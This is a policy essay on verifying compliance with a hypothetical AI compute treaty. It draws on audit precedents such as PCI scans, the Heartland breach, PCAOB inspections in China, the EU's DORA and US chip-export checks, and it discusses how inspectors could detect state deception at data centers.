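Researchers have measured how far security certificates in the payment-card industry fall short of what they seem to promise. Many merchants that sell online must have an approved company scan their website for weaknesses every three months. Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested those scans in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019).

Researchers built an online shop called BuggyCart, in which they could switch 35 known security weaknesses on or off, and had six card-industry scanning services examine it. None of the six fully followed the card industry's own scanning guidelines, and services issued certificates for sites that still had major weaknesses.

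The researchers also wrote a simple scanner that looked for a limited set of problems, and ran it on 1,203 real shopping websites. The scanner found that 86% of them had at least one violation that should have made them fail an assessment.

The figures describe scanners and websites as of 2019, and both have changed since. The 86% figure does not show that the merchants lied. Some may have ticked a box on the self-assessment questionnaire in good faith without understanding it, and others may have passed a scan and then changed the site. The BuggyCart result is better evidence about the examiners, because the researchers knew exactly which weaknesses BuggyCart contained.

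That design would transfer well. An inspectorate could test its methods in a hall where it already knew which servers were fake, and it could stage exercises in which one team hides equipment for another to find. Without such trials, nobody would know how far to discount the 95% detection rate in the Fellgate finding.

An external scan also cannot show that a shop is secure, because it can find only weaknesses visible from the internet. A shopper who sees a security seal on the site is unlikely to know about this limit.

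### Heartland

Heartland Payment Systems, an American company that processed card payments for merchants, passed its PCI assessment in April 2008. Intruders had entered its corporate network in late 2007 through a flaw in a web page, and during 2008 they reached the payment systems and copied card numbers passing through them. Heartland announced the breach in January 2009. Prosecutors later said the intruders had stolen about 130 million card numbers.

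Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March 2009. Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, argued that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. On this view, Heartland's compliance had lapsed and the standard had not failed. Heartland's chief executive blamed the assessors, who had told him in their reports that the company was secure. In 2018, two of Heartland's insurers sued the assessment firm, Trustwave, which denied responsibility.

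Visa's argument is partly right, because an assessment describes a company at one time, and a single careless change to a firewall can make the company noncompliant the next day. But the standard had more than 200 detailed requirements, and investigators who search a breached company will nearly always find one it had neglected. If every breach is treated as proof that the company was no longer compliant, no breach can ever be evidence of a fault in the standard or the assessor's work.

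A treaty body would be tempted to use the same defence. If intelligence agencies discovered a secret training run at a site that inspectors had cleared in March, the inspectorate could reply that the site was compliant in March. To prevent this, the treaty could require every finding to name the violations that the inspection should have detected if they were present, as the Fellgate finding does for 1,000 missing accelerators. If one of those violations was later discovered, outsiders would investigate the inspectors as well as the host.

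Readers can also misunderstand an honest report. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *The Delve Scandal*, the conduct alleged against Delve is probably not typical, but customers may still accept SOC 2 reports without scrutinizing their scope.

LiteLLM is an example of what such a customer could miss. Malicious versions of its software were available for about 40 minutes, and even a thorough SOC 2 report is not evidence that a specific file was safe at a specific time.

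Under a treaty, a government could deliberately misrepresent what inspectors found. The inspectors at Fellgate reached no conclusion on what the accelerators computed, but the host's foreign minister could still announce that international inspectors had cleared the site, and few voters in other countries would read the finding. An inspectorate could reduce this risk by opening each finding with the question the inspectors answered and the questions they did not, and by avoiding words such as "compliant" and "cleared". It should also have the right to correct a government in public.

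### Telling a fault from deceit

When inspectors find something wrong, they also have to judge whether anyone intended it. In Cankaya's design for network taps, a hash mismatch might come from an attempt to cheat, a stray particle that flipped a bit in a memory chip, or an error by the evaluation software in an unusual case. Inspectors can't tell which from the mismatch alone.

The design relies on deterrence. A state that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time, so inspectors can deter it if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If a cheating host could persuade the other parties that half of its detected violations were malfunctions, its expected harm would fall by half, and inspectors would have to detect twice as many violations to compensate.

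Cankaya proposes testing the equipment thoroughly before the agreement depends on it, to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them. The parties would also agree on a series of steps, each revealing more to the investigators, that ends in a judgment of error or malice. The draft leaves open how those steps would work.

A record of normal faults would make those judgments much easier. Suppose tests had shown that an honest site loses its loading-dock records about once a year, at random. An honest site would then have about a 0.2% chance of three or more such gaps in one quarter. An inspectorate that watched 200 sites would examine 800 site-quarters a year, so it should expect one or two honest sites to show this pattern each year. Three gaps would therefore justify a visit but not yet an accusation.

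The same caution applies to a single gap. Suppose the inspectors thought there was a 2% chance that Fellgate's government was moving servers in secret, and that a gap like the one at the dock was ten times as likely if it was than if it wasn't. The gap would raise their estimate to about 17%. If the power readings then turned out level, and level readings were five times as likely at an honest site, the estimate would drop back to about 4%. The starting figures are invented, and states would argue over them, but this method would force each side to state how much weight it gives each piece of evidence, which is easier to debate than whether the other side is lying.

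Inspectors can also test the building owner's claim that a software update caused the gap in the loading dock's records. If the same update went to every door at Fellgate, the other doors should have lost records too. The supplier of the badge software would know when it released the update and whether other customers had complained. The claim would be much less credible if only the loading dock at one site had lost records.

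Some faults will never have a clear explanation. A treaty could allow each site a certain number of unexplained faults a year and require it to accept extra inspections beyond that. Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on certain faults in the computers that evaluate the evidence, because somebody could trigger a fault on purpose to pass one bit of information out of the site. Twenty bits a year would be useless for stealing a model's weights, but one bit is enough to answer a question such as whether a large training run has begun. The host therefore has its own interest in keeping faults rare and in examining devices that the inspecting state supplied.

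### Signs that an inspector could use

None of the following signs proves deceit, and each has an innocent explanation that inspectors should check before reporting a suspicion.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that are too uniform | Real logs from different shifts and companies vary | Software fills in standard fields | Fields that people complete themselves, and the same records at similar sites |
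| No incidents or repairs | Large sites have breakdowns and mistakes | Staff do not record small problems | Spare-parts orders, and the manufacturer's repair records |
| Samples that the host chose | The host may have prepared those items | Staff wanted to save the inspectors time | A new random sample from the full list |
| Work finished implausibly fast | Someone may have skipped it | A larger team, or automated tests | Time stamps and the names of those who did the work |
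| Gaps in several records at the same time | Independent systems rarely fail together | A shared power supply or software update | Whether other equipment with the same supply or update failed too |
| Three companies with identical accounts | Separate records usually disagree in small ways | The companies reconciled their figures beforehand | The original records from before the reconciliation |

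A record without incidents deserves more attention than it usually gets. DeepDelver reports that Delve's staff reassured customers that none of them had ever failed an audit. If each of 100 honest companies had only a 5% chance of a recordable security incident during its audit period, the chance that none of them would have one is 0.6%. The same reasoning applies to hardware. If 3% of Fellgate's 100,000 accelerators failed in a year, it would have to repair or replace about 250 a month. An inventory that listed the same serial numbers in March as in December would be more suspicious than one with a few hundred changes.

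### Defences

Random selection is the cheapest defence, and inspectors should insist on it even when the host seems helpful. It does not protect against a false list, and the outside data that could expose one is also limited. The chip maker can confirm how many accelerators it shipped to the country but not how many are still at Fellgate, and it may belong to a rival state that has reasons to exaggerate. Inspectors should look for disagreements between sources and ask the host about each one before drawing a conclusion.

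A second inspection team can reveal that the first was careless or captured, provided that it does not know what the first team found and did not work from the same notes. Suppose a fake server would fool a team 30% of the time. It would fool both teams only 9% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but still 30% of the time if both used the same test and the fake was built to pass it. The second team should therefore use a different method. If the first team opens the cases and counts the chips, the second should run a calculation on them.

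## Where governments already depend on audits across borders

Random draws, outside data and second teams help only if the host admits the inspectors. Governments have already had to settle the question of access in company accounting, banking, chip exports and security certification, where they rely on audits across borders.

### Chinese audit files and the American regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the work of accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Its authority extends to foreign firms, so if a Shanghai firm audits a company listed in New York, PCAOB staff may read the firm's work papers and question its employees. The PCAOB judges the auditor's work and does not audit the company again.

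More than 50 jurisdictions complied with these inspections, and only China and Hong Kong did not, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. Chinese officials insisted on a cooperation agreement before any access, and on reviewing the papers before the Americans saw them. The PCAOB had signed such agreements with more than 20 other authorities, some of which had similar laws, according to its 2021 report, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*. It could not reach an agreement with China that both sides carried out.

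China's concern had some basis, because an auditor's file on a state-owned oil or telecoms company may describe government contracts, and Chinese secrecy law restricts sending such papers abroad. According to Nicodemus (2020), China offered a trial joint inspection of one state-owned company in August 2020, but the offer did not end the dispute.

Congress then set a deadline in the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that Chinese authorities were blocking its inspections, companies that used the uninspected auditors would lose the right to trade on American markets. The board made its first such finding in December 2021, which put roughly 200 companies at risk of a ban in 2024.

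On 26 August 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and China's finance ministry. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) on the agreement lists three commitments:

1. The PCAOB alone chooses the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
2. Its staff can see complete work papers with nothing blanked out, and can keep information as needed.
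3. They can interview and take testimony from anyone who worked on the audits.

The parties have not published the agreement, as the law firm Davis Polk points out, and they described it differently. The CSRC said that papers would reach the Americans through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews. The PCAOB called its access "direct". The two accounts may be compatible, since the PCAOB itself said that the CSRC arranged for witnesses to appear in the first round. But a witness may speak less freely if their government arranged the interview.

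For sensitive information, the two sides agreed on view-only procedures, which let PCAOB staff see unredacted pages but set tighter rules on what they may take away. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* noted that the two sides still had to agree on how to use and protect some kinds of data, such as personal details. It also said that China's insistence that the Americans were inspecting auditors, not the listed companies, might become a reason to withhold information about those companies.

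According to Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between US PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*, the PCAOB can pass information, including restricted data, to the SEC, which can use it in enforcement cases. A financial regulator needs that power to punish fraud. Fellgate's government would instead want a ban on the inspectorate passing anything to a member state's other agencies.

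### The first inspections in Hong Kong

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), they inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong, and reviewed eight audits. They deliberately chose audits of the kinds that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies.

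The inspectors first chose the audits of five listed companies. After getting more detail, they added one audit at each firm in which that firm had worked for a different lead auditor. They chose the eighth audit after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. An AI inspectorate should have the same freedom to start with the sites a host least wants to show and to add a data hall after seeing the first one.

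The firms and the Chinese authorities learned of the initial choices only after the signing, but they still had some notice. Notice does less harm with audit papers than it would with accelerators, because American rules forbid auditors from deleting anything from a finished file.

The PCAOB tested the document rules by asking for copies in two batches, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end. It reported that both arrived on time and that nobody withheld or redacted anything. On 15 December, it withdrew its finding of obstruction.

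If 30 people had worked five days a week for all nine weeks, they would have spent 1,350 person-days, or about 170 per audit. That is an upper limit, since some of them were taking testimony for separate investigations. It is still far more than the 12 person-days needed to open 295 servers at Fellgate, which suggests that examining a developer's records would take much more labor than counting its chips.

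Access did not mean that the audits were good. In a statement published by CCH (2022), Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said audit firms in China and Hong Kong still had to improve their work and the PCAOB needed continued access. In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits it had reviewed and in three of the four at PwC in Hong Kong. In such cases, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB described the early findings as typical of first inspections elsewhere.

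The second round, in 2023, covered about a dozen Chinese companies, including Tencent Music, Didi and NetEase, according to unnamed sources in Accounting Today's *PCAOB renews inspections in China as tensions mount*. Inspectors picked three or four clients of each audit firm. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the board aimed to review companies that made up 99% of the market value of US-listed firms with Chinese or Hong Kong auditors. Choosing by value works here because a few large companies account for most of the money that investors could lose. The equivalent for AI would be to cover 99% of declared accelerators, but a state that wanted to cheat would probably use the remaining 1% or accelerators it had not declared.

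### The agreement in 2026

The inspections continue four years on, but American officials have become more suspicious. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that oversight of Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the PCAOB's new leaders (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). Roland (2026) writes in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* that the new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement.

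In October, the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice finance minister in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). He was the first PCAOB chair to visit the mainland since the agreement took effect. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards for inspections in China.

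The suspicion comes from a weakness in the method. The PCAOB can tell whether it received the papers it asked for, but it has more difficulty telling whether a firm kept a second set or whether officials had coached the witnesses. Its finding of complete access is therefore evidence of cooperation, but weaker evidence that the papers and testimony were genuine. A finding that Fellgate's host had cooperated fully would have the same limit.

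### European banks and their cloud providers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, governs how banks, insurers and other financial companies manage the risks of their computer systems, including those that cloud companies run for them.

A European bank that rented servers at Fellgate could read the cloud company's SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. European regulators decided that these were not enough for functions a bank cannot do without, such as payments. The provider chooses the scope of those documents, while the bank is accountable for any failure.

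Under a supplementary regulation of 2024, a bank may use certificates and audit reports for such functions only if it checks that they are current and cover the systems it depends on, that the auditor is competent, and that the auditor tested whether the controls worked. The bank must also have a contractual right to ask for a wider scope and must keep its own right to audit. Even then, it may not rely on the documents alone over time.

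Those conditions amount to a list of the ways a certificate can mislead its reader, and treaty parties that wanted to use commercial audits as supporting evidence could adopt the list almost unchanged.

DORA also requires contracts for critical functions to give the bank, anyone it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights to enter, inspect and audit the provider, and to copy important documents on site. If an audit would affect the rights of other customers, the bank and the provider can agree on another way to provide the same assurance. This resembles managed access, except that the bank and the provider settle the substitute in their contract rather than during a dispute over entry.

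If every bank used these rights separately, a large cloud company would receive hundreds of audit teams. Banks may therefore pool their audits. They agree on the questions, send one team and share the results. European financial companies have audited the large American cloud providers in this way through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. Unlike the readers of a SOC 2 report, the banks in a pool set the scope themselves. Under an AI treaty, small states without specialists could likewise agree on common questions for an inspectorate to answer at Fellgate.

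### European supervisors at the cloud company's door

Banks' audit rights do not help if hundreds of banks depend on one provider whose failure could stop them all. DORA therefore gives the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets direct power over the providers they designate as critical. One of the three leads the oversight of each provider, and its staff form an examination team with staff from national regulators.

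The team may ask for information, interview staff, enter offices and operations centers, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. It must normally give reasonable notice, but may skip it in an emergency or when notice would defeat the inspection's purpose. Team members have a duty of professional secrecy and must try not to disrupt the provider's customers outside the financial sector.

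A provider that refuses can face a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with $100 billion in annual turnover, that is about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million over six months. As a last resort, national regulators can also order banks to suspend or end their contracts with a provider, which would probably worry a cloud company more than the fine.

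These powers are much weaker outside the EU. A critical provider based elsewhere must set up a subsidiary inside the EU, so that the supervisors have someone to deal with. If they still need to visit a site outside the EU, the provider must consent and must use that site to serve European financial companies. The supervisors must also notify the other country's authority, which may object. So if Fellgate stood outside the EU, either the cloud company or Fellgate's government could stop the visit, and the supervisors would have to reach their conclusions from the documents they had.

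Even friendly states do not give one another's officials the right to inspect data centers on their territory. Under a treaty, states would have to consent to inspections in advance, because a state that could refuse each visit would refuse any that might expose a violation.

On 18 November 2025, the authorities published their first list of critical providers, naming 19. The list includes the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as Equinix and Interxion, whose main business is data-center space. Interxion belongs to Digital Realty, whose German SOC 2 report left out customers' systems and the cables between them. European supervisors can look beyond those limits because their powers extend to any system that contributes to a service for financial companies. They have had these powers over named providers for only about a year, and little appears to be public about any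 on-site inspection.

### Foreign data centers that buy American chips

Since 2022, the United States has required export licenses for the most advanced AI chips sold to China, and in 2023 it extended the requirement to many other countries, including the Gulf states. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

In autumn 2024, the bureau opened its Validated End User program to data centers. A data center that passed a review could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Sites in China or other countries under an American arms embargo were not eligible.

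Applicants had to describe their owners, current and expected customers, network, physical security, cybersecurity and procedures for preventing diversion of the chips. They also had to accept on-site reviews by American officials and report regularly on what they had received. A committee from several departments decided on the applications, and the US government could ask the host government for assurances about the security of the technology.

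These conditions intrude on the business more than any state would accept from a rival. From a customer list alone, the visitors could learn who was developing AI at the site and how much capacity each one rented. The main protection for such information is that the American government normally treats license applications as confidential, which keeps it from competitors but not from the government itself.

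In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a wider rule, the AI diffusion framework, which limited how many chips most countries could receive and gave approved data-center companies easier terms. Its security conditions drew heavily on the strictest level of FedRAMP, the U.S. government's program for approving cloud services. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Since then, Washington has mostly negotiated with individual governments and companies.

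The Gulf states are the main example. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November, the Commerce Department approved chip exports to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, capped at the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators each. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department would monitor.

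Checking that one of these buyers still has its chips would be a smaller version of the count at Fellgate. A buyer with 35,000 accelerators, eight to a server, would have 4,375 servers. To have a 95% chance of detecting that 1,000 accelerators were missing, an American team would have to open about 104 servers, which would take two people a little over two days. The Commerce Department has not said publicly how it will count the chips.

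### What outside assessors check

Outside assessors have a limited part in these export conditions. In the FedRAMP program, accredited private firms test a cloud company against a fixed list of security controls, such as access, encryption, logs, staff screening and building entry. The strictest level has more than 400 controls. Like a SOC 2 audit, this assessment concerns security. It would help to show that a thief could not easily steal a model from an Emirati site, but it would not show whether the site was training a model for a Chinese customer.

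American officials handle questions about diversion and customers themselves, partly by comparing the company's declarations with what the government knows from other sources. An assessor hired by the operator could not make that comparison. Letting such an assessor decide whether the operator kept its chips would also be a poor idea, for the same reasons that made Gujarat's pollution auditors lenient.

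Since January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has considered licenses to sell some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China case by case. An independent laboratory in the United States must first test the product and confirm its performance, and the Chinese buyer must have adequate security procedures. The laboratory's test is easy to define and reveals nothing about the customer. A treaty could use laboratories in the same way to establish how much computing power each declared type of chip can supply.

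The bureau also sends officials to check how foreign buyers use controlled goods, including in China, where the commerce ministry has to cooperate. These checks had often stalled. In October 2022, the bureau announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, it would put the company on a list of buyers it could not verify. After another 60 days, it would begin moving the company to the Entity List, which cuts buyers off from most American technology. By December, it had completed checks on about 25 Chinese companies and removed them from the unverified list. The threat seems to have quickly led to more cooperation, at least for companies that could pass a check.

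These visits are the closest thing to American inspections of hardware in China. But the bureau has only about a dozen officers stationed abroad, and confirming that a company exists and has its equipment is much less intrusive than searching its data halls.

### Certificates that cross borders

National accreditation bodies recognize one another's work through an international arrangement that covers ISO/IEC 27001. Its members include ANAB in the United States and the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment (CNAS). A certificate from a CNAS-accredited firm in Shanghai should therefore carry the same weight with a buyer in Chicago as one from an ANAB-accredited firm.

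The arrangement relies on peer evaluation. At least every four years, assessors from other members visit an accreditation body, read its files and watch some of its assessments. American and Chinese members accept the same process without either government having had to threaten the other.

However, the visitors are checking accreditors, who check certification firms, who check companies. Evaluators of CNAS would learn something about how it supervises firms, and might watch a firm at work, but they would not examine a Chinese data center on another country's behalf. The arrangement is also a contract between organizations and does not oblige a government to accept a certificate for its own purposes or to admit anyone to a sensitive site.

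China used that freedom in 2010, when several ministries and agencies issued a notice on the security of ISO/IEC 27001 certification itself. Broadly, the notice kept outside certification firms away from systems that handle state secrets. Operators of other important systems had to use firms approved by the Chinese regulator, make confidentiality agreements with them and inform the authorities. The concern was that auditors collect information an attacker would want, such as network drawings, lists of weaknesses and the names of the people in charge.

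Later Chinese rules also constrain foreign auditors. To certify companies in China, a foreign certification firm needs a Chinese entity that the regulator has approved, not just a representative office. Rules that took effect in September 2021 forbid penetration tests on critical information infrastructure without permission from the authorities or the operator. That year's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. In 2023, China widened its counterespionage law to cover more documents and data related to national security, a few months after police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm.

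The United States shares China's caution and restricts foreign-owned firms that want to work with classified information. Both countries would probably treat a large AI cluster as sensitive, so the sites that matter most to a treaty are those where national control already overrides mutual recognition.

Domestic law can change to fit an agreement. China's secrecy rules for companies listed abroad used to provide for on-site inspections led mainly by Chinese regulators. The CSRC removed that provision in early 2023, after the first PCAOB inspections. Under an AI treaty, every host country would need to make a similar change before the first visit, because otherwise a data-center manager who answered an inspector's question might be committing a crime.

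### How close each case comes to an AI treaty

The closest precedent should be the one in which a state gives a rival government's officials access to material it considers sensitive and cannot choose what they see. The precedents below are ranked by that measure.

| Rank | Case | Closest to an AI treaty in | Furthest from it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PCAOB inspections in China | Officials of a rival state choose sensitive files and question staff | They read records of past work, and China inspects nothing in return |
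| 2 | American chip-export conditions | Officials can visit data centers and check on accelerators | The strictest terms apply to partners, who want the chips |
| 3 | DORA | Visitors examine shared data centers and must respect other customers | Inspections outside the EU need consent each time |
| 4 | Mutual recognition of accreditation | The United States and China accept the same checks on each other | Nobody checks a claim made by a state |

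The order of the top two is debatable. An inspector of accelerators could learn more about the job from a visit to Abu Dhabi than from a reading room in Hong Kong. But the Emirates have a strong interest in convincing Washington, and have agreed to conditions that neither the United States nor China would accept from the other. Distrust is the harder problem for a treaty, and the PCAOB agreement is the only one of the four that gave officials access despite considerable distrust.

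### Market access as leverage

A skeptic could say these cases prove little, because in each one the visiting side controlled a market that the host wanted to enter. The PCAOB's announcement of its success supports this objection. In it, the board's chair, Erica Williams, said the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB 2022).

The history supports her, but it also shows that leverage alone was not enough. Chinese companies sold shares in New York throughout the deadlock, so the United States had leverage for years, yet China agreed to inspections only after Congress set a specific penalty and a date. The bureau's 60-day rule for end-use checks worked in much the same way.

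DORA also fits the objection, because a cloud company that refuses an inspection risks losing its European banking customers. Under the chip rules, the visiting side controls the supply of a product rather than access to a market, but the effect is similar. Mutual recognition is the exception, because both sides gain from accepting each other's certificates and neither could impose it. It is also the least intrusive of the four. In the arrangements that let visitors see something sensitive, the visiting side had something it could withhold if refused.

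Leverage of this kind can also lead the host to leave the arrangement. Two weeks before the 2022 agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of complying with the rules, but leaving also meant that American officials would have no right to inspect their future audits. A state offered access to chips in return for admitting inspectors might likewise prefer to make its own chips. The Chinese government has at times discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's.

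An agreement between the United States and China would not have to depend on market incentives, because each country would both send and host inspectors. In the missile inspections at Votkinsk and in Utah, each side accepted inspectors because it wanted its own at the other's factory, and neither paid the other for access. If one side had refused inspectors, the other could have done the same.

Reciprocity works only if both sides want to see roughly equal amounts. If the United States had five sites like Fellgate for every one in China, it would be offering more access than it received, and American companies would object. The side that was ahead might also conclude that it could learn enough without inspections, from satellites and intelligence agencies. Closing one's own sites to inspectors is a weak response to a partner who has already decided to cheat, because that partner may care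 more about finishing its training run than about seeing the other side's data centers.

Commercial leverage would still be useful with states that have few accelerators. The United States and its allies could make inspection a condition of buying chips, roughly as the Gulf states have accepted, and could include the 60-day limit on obstruction in the terms. This would give an inspectorate access to sites in perhaps dozens of countries before the two largest AI powers had agreed to admit each other. The arrangement would resemble the early PCAOB system, in which more than 50 jurisdictions complied but the one that mattered most to the regulator refused.
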